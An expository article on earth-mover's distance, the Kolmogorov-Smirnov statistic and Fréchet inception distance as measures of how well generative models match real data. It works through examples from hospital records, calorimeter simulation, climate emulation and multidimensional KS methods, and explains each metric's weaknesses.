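# Earth-mover's distance, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Fréchet inception distance as measures of fit for generative models, and their weaknesses

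## Comparing a generative model's output with real data

The earth-mover's distance (EMD), the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measure how closely a generative model's output matches real data. A generative model learns from examples to produce new samples that resemble them. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which makes photo-realistic images, and the GPT models, which write text. Hospitals and researchers also use generative models to make synthetic patient records, which they can share more freely than real ones. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) discusses these systems alongside an older kind of model, the simulators that scientists write to reproduce a particular process, such as the firing of a neuron or the formation of galaxies. With both kinds, researchers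 need to know whether the output as a whole resembles real data.

Some generative models have a formula for the probability of any particular output, which statisticians call its likelihood. Checking whether the formula gives a high probability to real data kept out of training helps to show how well the model fits. This test works for models that build an output piece by piece, as GPT does with text, and for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps.

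Many other models have no usable formula for the probability of an output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other: a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an output such as an image, and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The trained generator produces an image in a single pass, but calculating the probability of a given image is much harder because it requires accounting for every list of random numbers that could have produced it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, call the exact calculation "almost always intractable". *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (2018) describes the same problem in particle physics, epidemiology and population genetics, where simulators readily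 produce samples but typically have no tractable likelihood.

Even where a likelihood exists, it can mislead. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), a review, cites work by Theis and colleagues showing that better samples need not mean a higher likelihood, or the reverse. For example, if noise replaces 99 of every 100 outputs of an excellent image model, the model still gives each real image at least a hundredth of its former probability. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use, this lowers the score by less than five points, and scores for images can run into the thousands.

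Whoever evaluates the model has no formula for the real data either, only a finite set of records. The practical approach, described in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016), is to draw a set of samples from the model and compare it with the set of real ones. People can do some of this by eye, and Bischoff and colleagues consider that a good first check. But Xu and colleagues warn that human judges tend to focus on the visual quality of individual images and neglect the distribution as a whole. For example, someone looking at twenty convincing faces could fail to notice that the model never produces anyone over sixty.

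### Distributions, densities and sparse regions

A small table of ten invented patients is enough to define the terms. The patients come from a ward that treats young people with sports injuries and older people recovering from hip operations.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 20 | 22 | 24 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
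| Stay (days) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 26 |

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every range of possible outcomes. Here it gives the chance that the ward's next patient is, for example, over 75 and stays less than a week. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, but the ten patients are samples from it, and each stands for a tenth of the probability.

Density is probability per unit of space. For age alone, the unit is a year. Seven of the ten patients are between 70 and 80, so the density there is about 0.07 per year. Between 20 and 30 it is about 0.03, and the table has no patients from 30 to 69. For age and stay together, the unit is a rectangle one year wide and one day high. An image with a million pixels has a million dimensions, and no dataset is large enough to estimate density in that many dimensions by counting samples in small boxes.

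The cumulative distribution function gives the share of the data at or below each value. For age, it reaches 0.3 at 24, stays flat until 70, then rises to 0.7 at 74 and 1 at 80. It is flat across ages with no patients and steep where there are many.

The mean is the ordinary average, here an age of 59 years and a stay of 7 days. No patient in the table is close to this average. Covariance measures whether two variables rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each patient's difference from the mean age by the same patient's difference from the mean stay, then averaging the ten products. Here it is 96.2, positive mainly because the young patients leave early and the oldest stays longest. Patient J alone contributes 399 of the 962 points in the sum, so a single unusual record can change a covariance a good deal. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance, a measure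 of spread.

A mode is a peak in the density. In work on generative models, the word also refers to the cluster of samples around the peak. In the table, age has two modes, one in the early twenties and one in the mid-seventies. A tail is the region away from the bulk of the data, where the density is low. Length of stay has a long tail, with nine patients leaving within eight days and Patient J staying for 26.

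High-density regions are the parts of the data space where samples are common, such as people in their seventies who stay about a week. Low-density regions are the parts where samples are rare. They come in at least three kinds, and models go wrong in them in different ways:

- **A tail**, such as very long stays. A model may cut the tail short, or stretch it too far.
- **A gap between clusters**, such as the ages from 25 to 69. Real samples are absent or nearly so, and the typical error is to put generated ones there.
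- **A small separate cluster.** Ten records are too few to show one. Suppose the ward's full file has 10,000 records, and 40 of them belong to people in their twenties who stayed about three weeks with the same rare bone infection. A model may miss this group entirely, or give it the wrong size.

Samples from a small cluster are rare even when the cluster is so tight that the density at its center is high. This rarity makes it harder for a model to learn the cluster from examples, and harder to detect the cluster's absence from a score.

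### What the three scores compare

EMD between two sets of samples is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, like reshaping one pile of earth into another. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. FID is computed from features, which are lists of numbers that a trained network, Inception-v3, produces for each image. It is the squared distance between two Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions fully determined by a mean and a covariance), one fitted to the features of the real images and one to those of the generated images.

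EMD and KS are commonly used for measurements, such as those in physical simulations and tables of records. Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026), in *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, scored synthetic records of people with diabetes using KS on each column separately and a simplified form of EMD on all the columns together. *Synthetic data generation*, a review of synthetic data for research on rare diseases, lists EMD under its other name, the Wasserstein distance, among the measures for validating such data. FID is used for images, and Bischoff and colleagues describe it as the most popular image distance based on a neural network's features.

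For all three measures, a lower value means the model's output is closer to the real data. Reports sometimes reverse the scale, so a reader should check its direction before comparing figures. Ortuño and colleagues, for example, give one minus the KS statistic, so that 1 is a perfect match.

### Realism, coverage and proportion

A model of the hospital ward could fail in several largely unrelated ways. It might regularly produce a few 50-year-olds, whom the ward never treats. This is a failure of realism, which concerns whether each individual record could have come from the real source. Another model might produce only people in their seventies who stay a week. Every record would be believable, but the young patients and the long stays would be missing. This is a failure of coverage, which researchers call mode collapse when the output shrinks to one or a few modes. A third model could produce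 every kind of patient, all of them believable, but in the wrong proportions, for example by making half of them young when three in ten of the ward's patients are.

The research literature usually calls realism "fidelity" and coverage "diversity". *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) defines diversity as samples varied enough to cover the variability of the real data. Proportion often has no name, which causes some confusion. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, consider a generated distribution that has the same center as the real one but is far wider. Its diversity could be scored high because it covers everywhere the real data reach, or low because few of its samples land where most real data lie. Räisä and colleagues accept either reading, provided that a measure uses it consistently. The high reading concerns only coverage, while the low reading also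 takes proportion into account.

A model can learn the shape of each cluster well and still get the clusters' proportions wrong. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. Some models learn the slope of the log density at each point, rather than the density itself. When two clusters lie far apart, the slopes inside each one are nearly the same whether the split between them is 50/50 or 80/20. The slopes differ clearly only in the space between the clusters, where there are hardly any training samples. Diffusion models can often still recover the right split because their training adds noise to the data, and with enough noise the clusters overlap.

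A measure of coverage may miss such an error. Many of these measures check only whether the generated samples reach the areas where real ones occur, called the support of the distribution. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* notes that comparing supports alone can give perfect scores to very different distributions. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a new measure of coverage, similarly criticizes most existing ones for reducing coverage to geometry.

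Another limitation of EMD, KS and FID is that each combines errors of realism, coverage and proportion into a single number. According to Räisä and colleagues, FID can tell good generators from bad ones but does not show why a particular generator did badly. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) splits the Wasserstein cost into one part that comes from a mismatch in support and another that comes from how the mass is distributed, but a reader cannot recover those parts from the usual total alone.

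Which failure matters most depends on what the samples are for. *On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records* (Achterberg, Haas and Spruit, 2024) gives the example of medical students who learn from synthetic records. The students need to see records from the full range of possible patients, so mode collapse would be a serious fault. A narrower set may be enough to train a single predictive model, as long as it preserves the patterns that the task depends on.

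A model that only reproduces its training data can also do well on all three questions, but it isn't useful. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* treats the absence of copying as a separate quality, generalization, which needs its own check.

### Why rare cases can matter more than their share

The 40 young patients with the bone infection make up 0.4 percent of the ward's file, and a model that replaces them with typical patients can still be right about the other 99.6 percent. This fault is negligible for an administrator who wants synthetic records to plan beds, because it changes the average stay by a little over an hour. But a team training software to recognize the infection would lose every example it needs.

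Medicine has many cases of the second sort. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that diagnostic value lies mainly in rare diseases, atypical presentations and subtle abnormalities, all of which are in the tails of clinical data. For example, a heart attack that brings only nausea and fatigue is easier to miss than one with crushing chest pain, and missing it can kill the patient. The value of a record therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on how often such patients appear.

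According to *Challenges and applications in generative AI for clinical tabular data in physiology*, generative models trained on imbalanced data tend to reproduce the frequent values and ignore the rarer ones, even when the rarer ones are important. The paper gives the example of cystic fibrosis, where data on healthy people far outnumber data on people with the disease.

A good score would offer some protection if it reliably got worse whenever this happened. In *Grade Inflation in Generative Models*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that EMD and several other common scores for two-dimensional data come out better than they should. They trace the problem to the scores weighting every data point equally, so 40 records in 10,000 get only 0.4 percent of the weight, whatever a user may need them for.

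## Computing the earth-mover's distance

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to reshape a pile of soil with the least effort. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) traces the problem's later history. Leonid Kantorovich and others applied it to logistics and economics in the 1940s, and in 1949 George Dantzig solved it numerically with linear programming, a general method for minimizing a quantity under constraints. Computer scientists much later used it to compare images. Jorge Stolfi suggested the name "earth mover's distance", which Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas used in *A Metric for Distributions with Applications to Image Databases* (1998).

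### The cheapest transport plan

A longer paper by the same three researchers, *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* (2000), defines the work of each move as the amount of mass multiplied by the distance it travels.

Suppose there are n real samples at the points x₁ to xₙ and m generated samples at the points y₁ to yₘ. Each real sample carries a mass pᵢ, normally 1/n, and each generated sample a mass qⱼ, normally 1/m. Then

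EMD = minimum over F of Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the ground distance between xᵢ and yⱼ, usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The amount of mass that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ is fᵢⱼ, and the transport plan F is the table of these amounts. In a valid plan, no amount is negative, the amounts leaving xᵢ add up to pᵢ, and the amounts arriving at yⱼ add up to qⱼ.

A plan may split one sample's mass among several destinations. Monge's original problem did not allow this, and Peyré and Cuturi point out that it may therefore have no solution when the two sets differ in size. For example, two real samples can't cover three generated ones unless at least one real sample is split.

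For continuous distributions P and Q, the plan is a joint distribution γ of pairs (x, y) in which x follows P and y follows Q. EMD is the smallest average distance between x and y over all such γ.

Rubner and colleagues also prove that EMD is a metric if the ground distance is a metric and the two total masses are equal, as they always are for probability distributions. This means that EMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and the EMD between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their EMDs to any third distribution.

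### The dual form

The same number is also the answer to a different problem, which mathematicians call the dual:

EMD = maximum over g of (average of g over the real samples − average of g over the generated samples)

The function g can be any function that assigns a number to every point in the space and has a slope of at most 1, so that |g(x) − g(y)| never exceeds the distance between x and y. Moving mass therefore changes its g-value by at most the distance moved, so the difference between the averages of g under the two distributions can't exceed the average distance that any plan moves the mass. By Kantorovich's duality theorem, the largest such difference over all choices of g equals the smallest average distance over all plans.

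For example, the real samples {−1, 1} and the generated samples {0, 0} both have a mean of 0, but the EMD between them is 1. The function g(x) = |x| averages 1 over the real samples and 0 over the generated ones, so EMD is at least 1. Each real sample is a distance of 1 from 0, so moving them both there shows that EMD is at most 1.

The choice g(x) = x gives the difference between the means, up to sign, so EMD is never smaller than the distance between the means. Rubner and colleagues used this fact to skip most of the EMD calculations in searches of 20,000 images. Readers can also use it to check published figures quickly, because an EMD smaller than the distance between the means, measured on the same scale, is a mistake.

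### One variable: sort and pair

With a single variable, crossing routes never shortens the total distance moved. To compute the EMD, one can therefore sort both lists, pair the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on, then average the distances between pairs. For real samples {0, 1, 2} and generated samples {0, 1, 5}, the paired distances are 0, 0 and 3, so the EMD is 1.

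The area between the two cumulative distribution functions gives the same answer and also works for lists of different lengths. Between 2 and 5, the real function is at 1 and the generated one is at 2/3. The gap is 1/3 high and 3 wide, so its area is 1.

Sorting N values takes on the order of N log N steps, which is practical even for millions of samples. Some formulas, however, leave out the division by N. Bischoff and colleagues, for instance, write the one-dimensional distance as a sum over the pairs, which would give 3 in this example.

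### Several variables: linear programming

Points in a plane have no natural order from lowest to highest, so sorting no longer works. Take two real samples, at (3, 4) and (6, 8), and two generated ones, at (6, 4) and (0, 0). The distances between them are:

| | Generated (6, 4) | Generated (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Real (3, 4)** | 3 | 5 |
| **Real (6, 8)** | 4 | 10 |

Computing the EMD requires comparing complete pairings, because matching the closest samples first can give too large an average distance. Here the closest pair is at distance 3, but matching it leaves the other two samples to be paired at distance 10, for an average of 6.5. The alternative pairing has distances of 5 and 4, and its average of 4.5 is the EMD.

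Trying every pairing quickly becomes infeasible. Peyré and Cuturi note that 70 samples on each side already allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ pairings. Efficient exact algorithms exist because the problem is a linear program, with both the cost and the constraints linear in the unknown amounts fᵢⱼ. For two sets of N equally weighted samples, the Hungarian method finds the best pairing in a number of steps proportional to N³, so doubling the samples multiplies the work by about eight. Memory can also run out, because 10,000 samples on each side produce a table of 100 million distances.

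More than one transport plan may achieve the minimum total distance. In an example from Peyré and Cuturi, the two samples from each set are at opposite corners of a square, so both possible pairings give the same total distance. A drawing of one optimal plan can therefore suggest that particular real and generated samples correspond when another pairing is equally good.

### Cheaper approximations

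**Binning** divides the space into boxes, counts the samples in each and moves mass between the box centers. Nguyen and colleagues do this for their two-dimensional data. The amount of computation then depends on the number of occupied boxes instead of the number of samples, but wide boxes hide differences. With boxes of width 2 starting at 0, the distance between {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 5} falls from 1 to 0.67, because the 2 moves to a center at 3 while the 5 is already at a center. With boxes of width 10, all the samples fall in the same box and the distance is zero.

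Bin width affected the results when Rubner and colleagues searched for photographs of brown horses in green fields by color. With coarse color bins, two simpler measures that compare only matching bins did better than EMD. With bins half as wide along each color axis, EMD did best among the histogram measures. But the number of narrow bins grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into 20 bins makes 400 boxes for two variables and 3.2 million for five. Rubner and colleagues got better results by grouping each image's colors into clusters, about nine on average, and moving mass between the cluster centers.

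**Sinkhorn's method** keeps the individual samples but changes the problem slightly by adding a penalty, ε Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ log fᵢⱼ, that favors plans spreading mass over many routes. The best plan then has the form fᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/ε). The computer starts with every vⱼ equal to 1, chooses the uᵢ so that the right amount leaves each real sample, then chooses the vⱼ so that the right amount reaches each generated sample. It repeats these two steps until both sets of totals are right. Each round takes about N² operations, and the multiplications suit graphics processors.

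The regularization strength ε controls how far the answer departs from EMD. For the four points in the table, where the EMD is 4.5, the transport cost of Sinkhorn's plan is 4.50 at ε = 0.1, 4.74 at ε = 1 and 5.40 at ε = 10. As ε grows further, the plan gets closer to splitting each real sample's mass equally between the two generated samples, and the cost approaches 5.5. A smaller ε gives a more accurate answer but typically needs more rounds, and it can make some of the Kᵢⱼ too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

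The blurring also gives identical sets a distance above zero. Comparing {0, 1} with itself at ε = 1 gives a transport cost of 0.27. A common correction is to compare each set with itself and subtract the average of those two costs from the cost between the sets. Since ε is in the same units as the ground distance, a value that works for one dataset may be far too large for another. A report that uses Sinkhorn's method should therefore give the value of ε.

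The **sliced Wasserstein distance** is the average of one-dimensional distances over many random directions. For each direction, every sample is projected onto a line and the distance is computed by sorting, which takes only N log N steps. Projecting the four points onto the horizontal axis gives a distance of 1.5, and the vertical axis gives 4. Neither exceeds the EMD of 4.5, because projection never lengthens a distance. The average is therefore a lower bound on the EMD, and Bischoff and colleagues explain that it does not converge to the EMD however many slices and samples are used.

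The shortfall grows with the number of variables. If a model shifts every sample by one unit in a single direction, the EMD is 1. The average over slices is about 0.64 with two variables, 0.08 with a hundred and 0.025 with a thousand, because most random directions are almost at right angles to the shift. Sliced distances are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of variables. Bischoff and colleagues warn that when two distributions differ in only a few directions, detecting the difference may take so many slices that slicing no longer saves computation. Choosing the directions based on the data can help.

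### Distances, units and scores

Research fields choose different ground distances. The survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) uses the name EMD for a sum of squared distances, which gives 9 instead of 1 for {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 5}. Bischoff and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance, whose standard definition is the square root of the average squared distance, which gives 1.73 for the same sets. Squaring gives long moves more weight, so it can change which of two models looks better.

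Rescaling a variable can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model of the hospital ward makes every patient two years too old but gets the stays right, while another gets the ages right but makes every stay a day too long. With age in years and stay in days, the EMDs are 2 and 1, so the second model scores better. Measuring stay in hours changes the EMDs to 2 and 24, and the first model then scores better.

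A common remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the real data. In the table of ten patients, the standard deviation is 24.4 years for age and 6.7 days for stay, so the two errors become 0.08 and 0.15. But one extreme value can inflate the standard deviation. Without Patient J, who stayed 26 days, the standard deviation of stay would be only 2.4 days, and the one-day error would count for almost three times as much. Sometimes it is better to set the scale by judgment, for example by deciding how many years of error in age matter as much as one day of error in stay.

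Many reports convert EMD into a score between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues use exp(−k·EMD) with k = 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. EMDs of 0.1 and 0.2 then become scores of 0.90 and 0.82, whereas k = 10 would give 0.37 and 0.14. The choice of k changes how good the scores look but not their order, so it can't correct a case where the worse model has the lower EMD.

Converting EMDs to scores before averaging them can change the order of the models. Suppose one model has EMDs of 0 and 2 on two columns, and another has 0.9 on both. The second has the lower average EMD, 0.9 against 1. With k = 1, however, the first has the higher average score, 0.57 against 0.41, because the conversion compresses large distances and so reduces the penalty for doing very badly on one column.

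### A few distant outliers

Since EMD multiplies mass by distance, a tiny amount of mass can dominate the total if it has to travel far enough. For 10,000 hospital records:

- One stay is 5,000 days too long: 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 days.
- Every stay is half a day too long: (10,000 × 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 days.

The first model has produced one absurd record, which a simple filter would remove, while the second gets every record wrong. EMD alone can't distinguish them, so it helps to check which moves contribute most to the total. Unlike the absurd record, rare records that are wrong by an ordinary distance barely change the EMD.

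Rubner and colleagues offer a ground distance that limits the effect, 1 − exp(−αd), where d is the ordinary distance and α sets how quickly the value approaches 1. The absurd record can then add no more than 1/10,000 to the total. But with α at 0.1 per day, an error of 100 days adds almost as much as one of 5,000, so a model that stretches a tail much too far receives only a small penalty. For their full image collection, Rubner and colleagues went back to plain Euclidean distance, which was faster and found more of the relevant pictures.

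### Calorimeter showers

A calorimeter is a detector that measures the energy of particles. A particle that hits it sets off a shower of secondary particles, which deposit energy throughout the detector. Physicists simulate these showers with a program called Geant4, which is accurate but slow, and they hope generative models can take over some of its work. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Generative Models in Calorimeter Shower Simulation* (Ahmad, Venkataswamy and Fox, 2024) tested three such models, using Geant4's showers as the real samples.

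Depending on the dataset, a shower is a list of between 368 and 40,500 energies, one for each small cell of the detector. Ahmad and colleagues reduce each shower to its total deposited energy and compute EMD between the distributions of that one number, rather than between the full lists. They do the same separately for other quantities, such as the shower's width and the share of cells that receive any energy. They treat EMD as a measure for individual features and use other distances for several correlated features at once.

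This is easy to compute and also makes physical sense. Physicists want a simulation to get the total energy right, and an error in it has a clear meaning. Euclidean distance between full lists of cell energies would be harder to interpret, because if energy lands in the wrong cell, the distance is the same whether the correct cell is adjacent or on the far side of the detector.

Ahmad and colleagues found EMD more sensitive than a visual comparison of histograms. For example, it clearly revealed that a model called CaloDiffusion got the share of active cells wrong in some layers. But one-variable distances can't detect errors in how quantities vary together. A model could match the energy distribution of every layer perfectly and still get the correlations between layers wrong. A separate check showed that another model, CaloScore, failed to reproduce the correlations between the energies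 in certain layers.

### Climate emulation

Earth system models, the large simulations behind climate projections, take too long to rerun for every new emissions scenario. In *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025) trained diffusion models to imitate three of them. The output for each month consists of world maps of temperature, precipitation, humidity and wind speed, which together contain tens of thousands of numbers.

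Bouabid and colleagues call EMD "computationally intractable for high-dimensional data" of this kind. The main difficulty is that a finite sample gives a biased estimate of EMD, and in many dimensions the bias shrinks extremely slowly as samples are added, so a useful answer would need a vast number of maps. The size of the linear program depends on the number of samples or clusters, and the time needed to solve it exactly rises with the cube of that number. Extra variables only make each distance slower to calculate.

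They therefore compute a separate EMD for each variable in each grid cell. In one dimension, the EMD matches quantiles, moving the emulator's median to the climate model's median, its 90th percentile to the climate model's 90th percentile, and so on. The EMD has the same units as the variable, so a uniform error of one degree gives an EMD of one degree. The separate distances can also be mapped to show where the emulator goes wrong, which a single global distance would not show.

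To compare places with different climates, Bouabid and colleagues divide each EMD by the standard deviation of the climate model's own variability in that cell. They treat a ratio below 0.5 as a good match. Without added greenhouse gases, the ratio was well below 0.5 in most regions. The maps also showed that the emulator reproduced wind speed and humidity poorly in the central United States and parts of eastern Europe, apparently because it had overfitted to simulations of the years 1850 to 1900. The error disappeared when the researchers removed all but one of the historical simulations from the training data. Errors in precipitation were harder to remove, especially in places with very dry months followed by very wet ones.

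The threshold of 0.5 is a fairly generous rule of thumb. Where monthly temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, an emulator that made every month 1.2 degrees too warm would have a ratio of 0.4 and pass. That error is hard to see in any single month, but it would matter a great deal to a planner who averages over many years. Bouabid and colleagues also compare means, variances and correlations, and recommend quantiles for checking the tails.

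## Computing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic in one and several dimensions

The KS statistic is the largest difference, across all possible thresholds, between the share of real samples at or below the threshold and the share of generated samples at or below it. Unlike EMD, it does not depend on how far probability mass has to move. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed the underlying test in 1933, and Nikolai Smirnov published a table for judging its results in 1948.

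### One variable

Let Fₙ(x) be the share of n real samples at or below x, and Gₘ(x) the share of m generated samples at or below x. The two-sample KS statistic is

D = maximum over x of |Fₙ(x) − Gₘ(x)|

The one-sample statistic replaces one of the two empirical cumulative distribution functions with one given by a formula. Evaluations of generative models normally use the two-sample version because the real data's distribution has no known formula.

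For the real samples {1, 2, 3, 4} and the generated samples {2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5}, the shares are:

| x | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Generated** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Gap** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.5, so D = 0.5. The shares change only at sample values, so no other values of x need checking. As with EMD for one variable, sorting the two lists takes most of the computing time.

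In the one-sample version, the distribution's formula rises smoothly while the share of samples at or below each value jumps, so computing D means checking the gap both just below and at each sample. For example, take the samples {1, 2, 3, 4} and a uniform distribution from 0 to 5. At 4, the formula gives 0.8 and the samples' share jumps from 0.75 to 1. The gap after the jump is 0.2, which ties for the largest, so D = 0.2.

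Like the dual form of EMD, KS is the largest difference between two averages of a function g, but for KS, g must equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it.

### Why units do not matter

Counting the samples below a threshold requires only their order, so D stays the same when days are converted to hours or logarithms are taken, since both preserve order. This avoids the problem that EMD had with the hospital ward, where measuring stays in hours instead of days reversed the ranking of two models. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (Harrison, Sutton and colleagues, 2015) lists this invariance among the test's advantages, but also notes that the test is less sensitive in the tails than near the median.

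However, D does not measure the size of an error. For {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 5}, D is 1/3. Replacing the 5 with 500 leaves D at 1/3, while EMD rises from 1 to 166. If the ranges of two sets don't overlap, D is 1 however far apart they are.

### Scoring each column separately

The easiest way to use KS on a dataset with several variables is to compute it separately for each column. As with one-variable EMDs, this misses errors in how the columns vary together. Suppose half the real samples are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), while half the generated samples are at (0, 1) and half at (1, 0). The two datasets have no samples in common, but both KS statistics are zero because each column is half zeros and half ones in both datasets.

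A model of the hospital ward could make the same mistake by shuffling the lengths of stay among the ten patients. The 20-year-old with a sports injury might then stay 26 days, and both columns would still match perfectly.

Hagen, Strube and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Proposed High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* that one-dimensional tests can make a generative model look better than it is. Their example comes from particle physics. A charged particle that crosses quartz faster than light travels through it gives off a cone of light. They simulated where and when this light reached the bottom of a quartz detector, and compared it with uniform background light. The histograms for each position coordinate and for time overlapped almost exactly, but a three-dimensional plot showed clearly different shapes.

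Column-by-column scoring is nevertheless common for synthetic tables. SDMetrics, a widely used Python library for comparing synthetic tables with real ones, scores columns of numbers or dates with *KSComplement*, which is one minus the column's KS statistic. KSComplement ignores missing values, so a model that left half the stays blank at random would score about as well as one that filled them all in.

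According to SDMetrics' *Quality* page, the Column Shapes score in the library's Quality Report is the average of the scores for all columns, with a different measure used for categorical columns. This average can hide one bad column. If 19 columns match perfectly and the twentieth has a KS statistic of 0.5, the average is 0.975. In the sample output on SDMetrics' *Single Table API* page, the Column Shapes score is 0.83, but one column scores only 0.63. The software also lists the separate scores, and anyone judging a published average should ask for them.

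Another part of the report, Column Pair Trends, covers relationships between columns. For two numerical columns it uses SDMetrics' *CorrelationSimilarity*:

score = 1 − |S − R| / 2

R and S are the correlations in the real and synthetic data. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it between −1 and 1. In the four-point example, R is 1 and S is −1, so the score is 0. Less extreme failures are easier to overlook. In the table of ten patients, the correlation between age and stay is 0.59, and synthetic data with no correlation between them would still score 0.71. Correlation also misses many curved relationships. If the youngest and oldest patients both stayed longest, the correlation could be zero even though stay depended strongly on age.

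Since version 0.27.0 (January 2026), the SDMetrics report has left out pairs of numerical columns whose correlation in the real data is between −0.5 and 0.5 (SDMetrics, 2026). Unrelated columns used to get high scores for staying unrelated, which raised the average. But under the new rule, a model is not penalized for introducing a strong correlation between two unrelated columns. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

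The SDMetrics report does not check three or more columns together. Its documentation explains that very close agreement at that level may mean the model has copied its training data. However, a model can match every pair of columns and still get every record wrong. Suppose the real records are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the generated ones are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). In both datasets, any two columns contain each combination of 0 and 1 exactly once, but the datasets have no records in common.

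Physicists have used similar shortcuts. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) describes the average over columns, which it calls mean KS, and a sliced KS, which uses projections as the sliced Wasserstein distance does. In the four-point example, projecting onto the rising diagonal puts the real samples at the two ends and the generated ones in the middle, which gives a KS statistic of 0.5. But projecting onto a slanted line adds the columns together, so the result again depends on their units.

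### Several variables have no single cumulative distribution function

With one variable, the shares of samples below and above a threshold add up to 1, so the gap between real and generated samples is the same size whichever share one uses.

With two variables, a threshold becomes a point, and the horizontal and vertical lines through it divide the plane into four quadrants. One could count the samples in any of them. The shares of samples in the four quadrants add up to 1, so three are independent. With d variables there are 2ᵈ regions, called orthants, and 2ᵈ − 1 independent shares, which is 31 for five variables and more than a million for twenty.

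The choice of quadrant affects the result. Suppose every real sample is at (1, 0), while half the generated samples are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). Counting the samples to the lower left of each point gives a largest gap of 0.5. Counting to the lower right gives a gap of 1, because the quadrant with its corner at (1, 0) contains all the real samples and none of the generated ones.

Every extension of KS to several variables therefore has to specify a family of regions. The statistic is the largest difference, across those regions, between the shares of the two datasets that fall inside. The family can't include every region. If it did, one could draw a tiny circle around each real sample, and the statistic would be 1 for any model that didn't reproduce the real samples exactly.

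### Quadrants

In 1983 the astronomer John Peacock proposed using all four quadrants around a corner and keeping the largest gap. The corner can be anywhere in the plane, but it is enough to try every combination of an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate from the data. That is still about N² corners for N samples, or Nᵈ with d variables, which comes to 10²⁰ for 10,000 samples of five variables.

Giovanni Fasano and Alberto Franceschini reduced the work in 1987 by putting corners only at the samples themselves. Hagen, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, extended this method to any number of variables and called it ddKS. It has three steps:

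1. Take each real and generated sample in turn as the corner, and divide the space into 2ᵈ orthants around it.
2. Find the share of real samples and the share of generated samples in each orthant.
3. Report the largest difference over all corners and orthants.

This takes about 2ᵈN² operations. A graphics processor can do many of them at once, and Hagen and colleagues found the running time stayed roughly constant up to about 10,000 samples per set in three dimensions. They also offer two approximations. One counts samples in boxes, which helps when N is large. The other replaces orthants with balls around d + 1 corners of the data space and needs only about (d + 1)N log N steps, which helps when d is large.

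More variables also make differences harder to detect. Hagen and colleagues (2020) compared two datasets that were half noise and half a sphere, of radius 50 in one and 45 in the other. ddKS always detected the difference with up to three variables, sometimes with four to eight, and never with nine or more. One likely reason is that nine variables make 512 orthants, so each orthant around a point in the middle of the data holds only about 0.2 percent of the samples.

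Putting corners only at samples can also make the score change sharply when one sample moves. *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (Jacobs, Namjoo and Phillips, 2025) demonstrates this with points along a diagonal line. A small version of the example has 100 real samples, 50 at (2, 2) and 50 at (3, 3), and 100 generated ones, 50 at (1, 1) and 50 at (4, 4). No quadrant with its corner at a sample gives a gap above 0.5. If one real sample moves from (3, 3) to (3.5, 1.5), the quadrant to its upper left holds the other 99 real samples and no generated ones, so the score jumps to 0.99. Peacock's method gives 1 both before and after the move.

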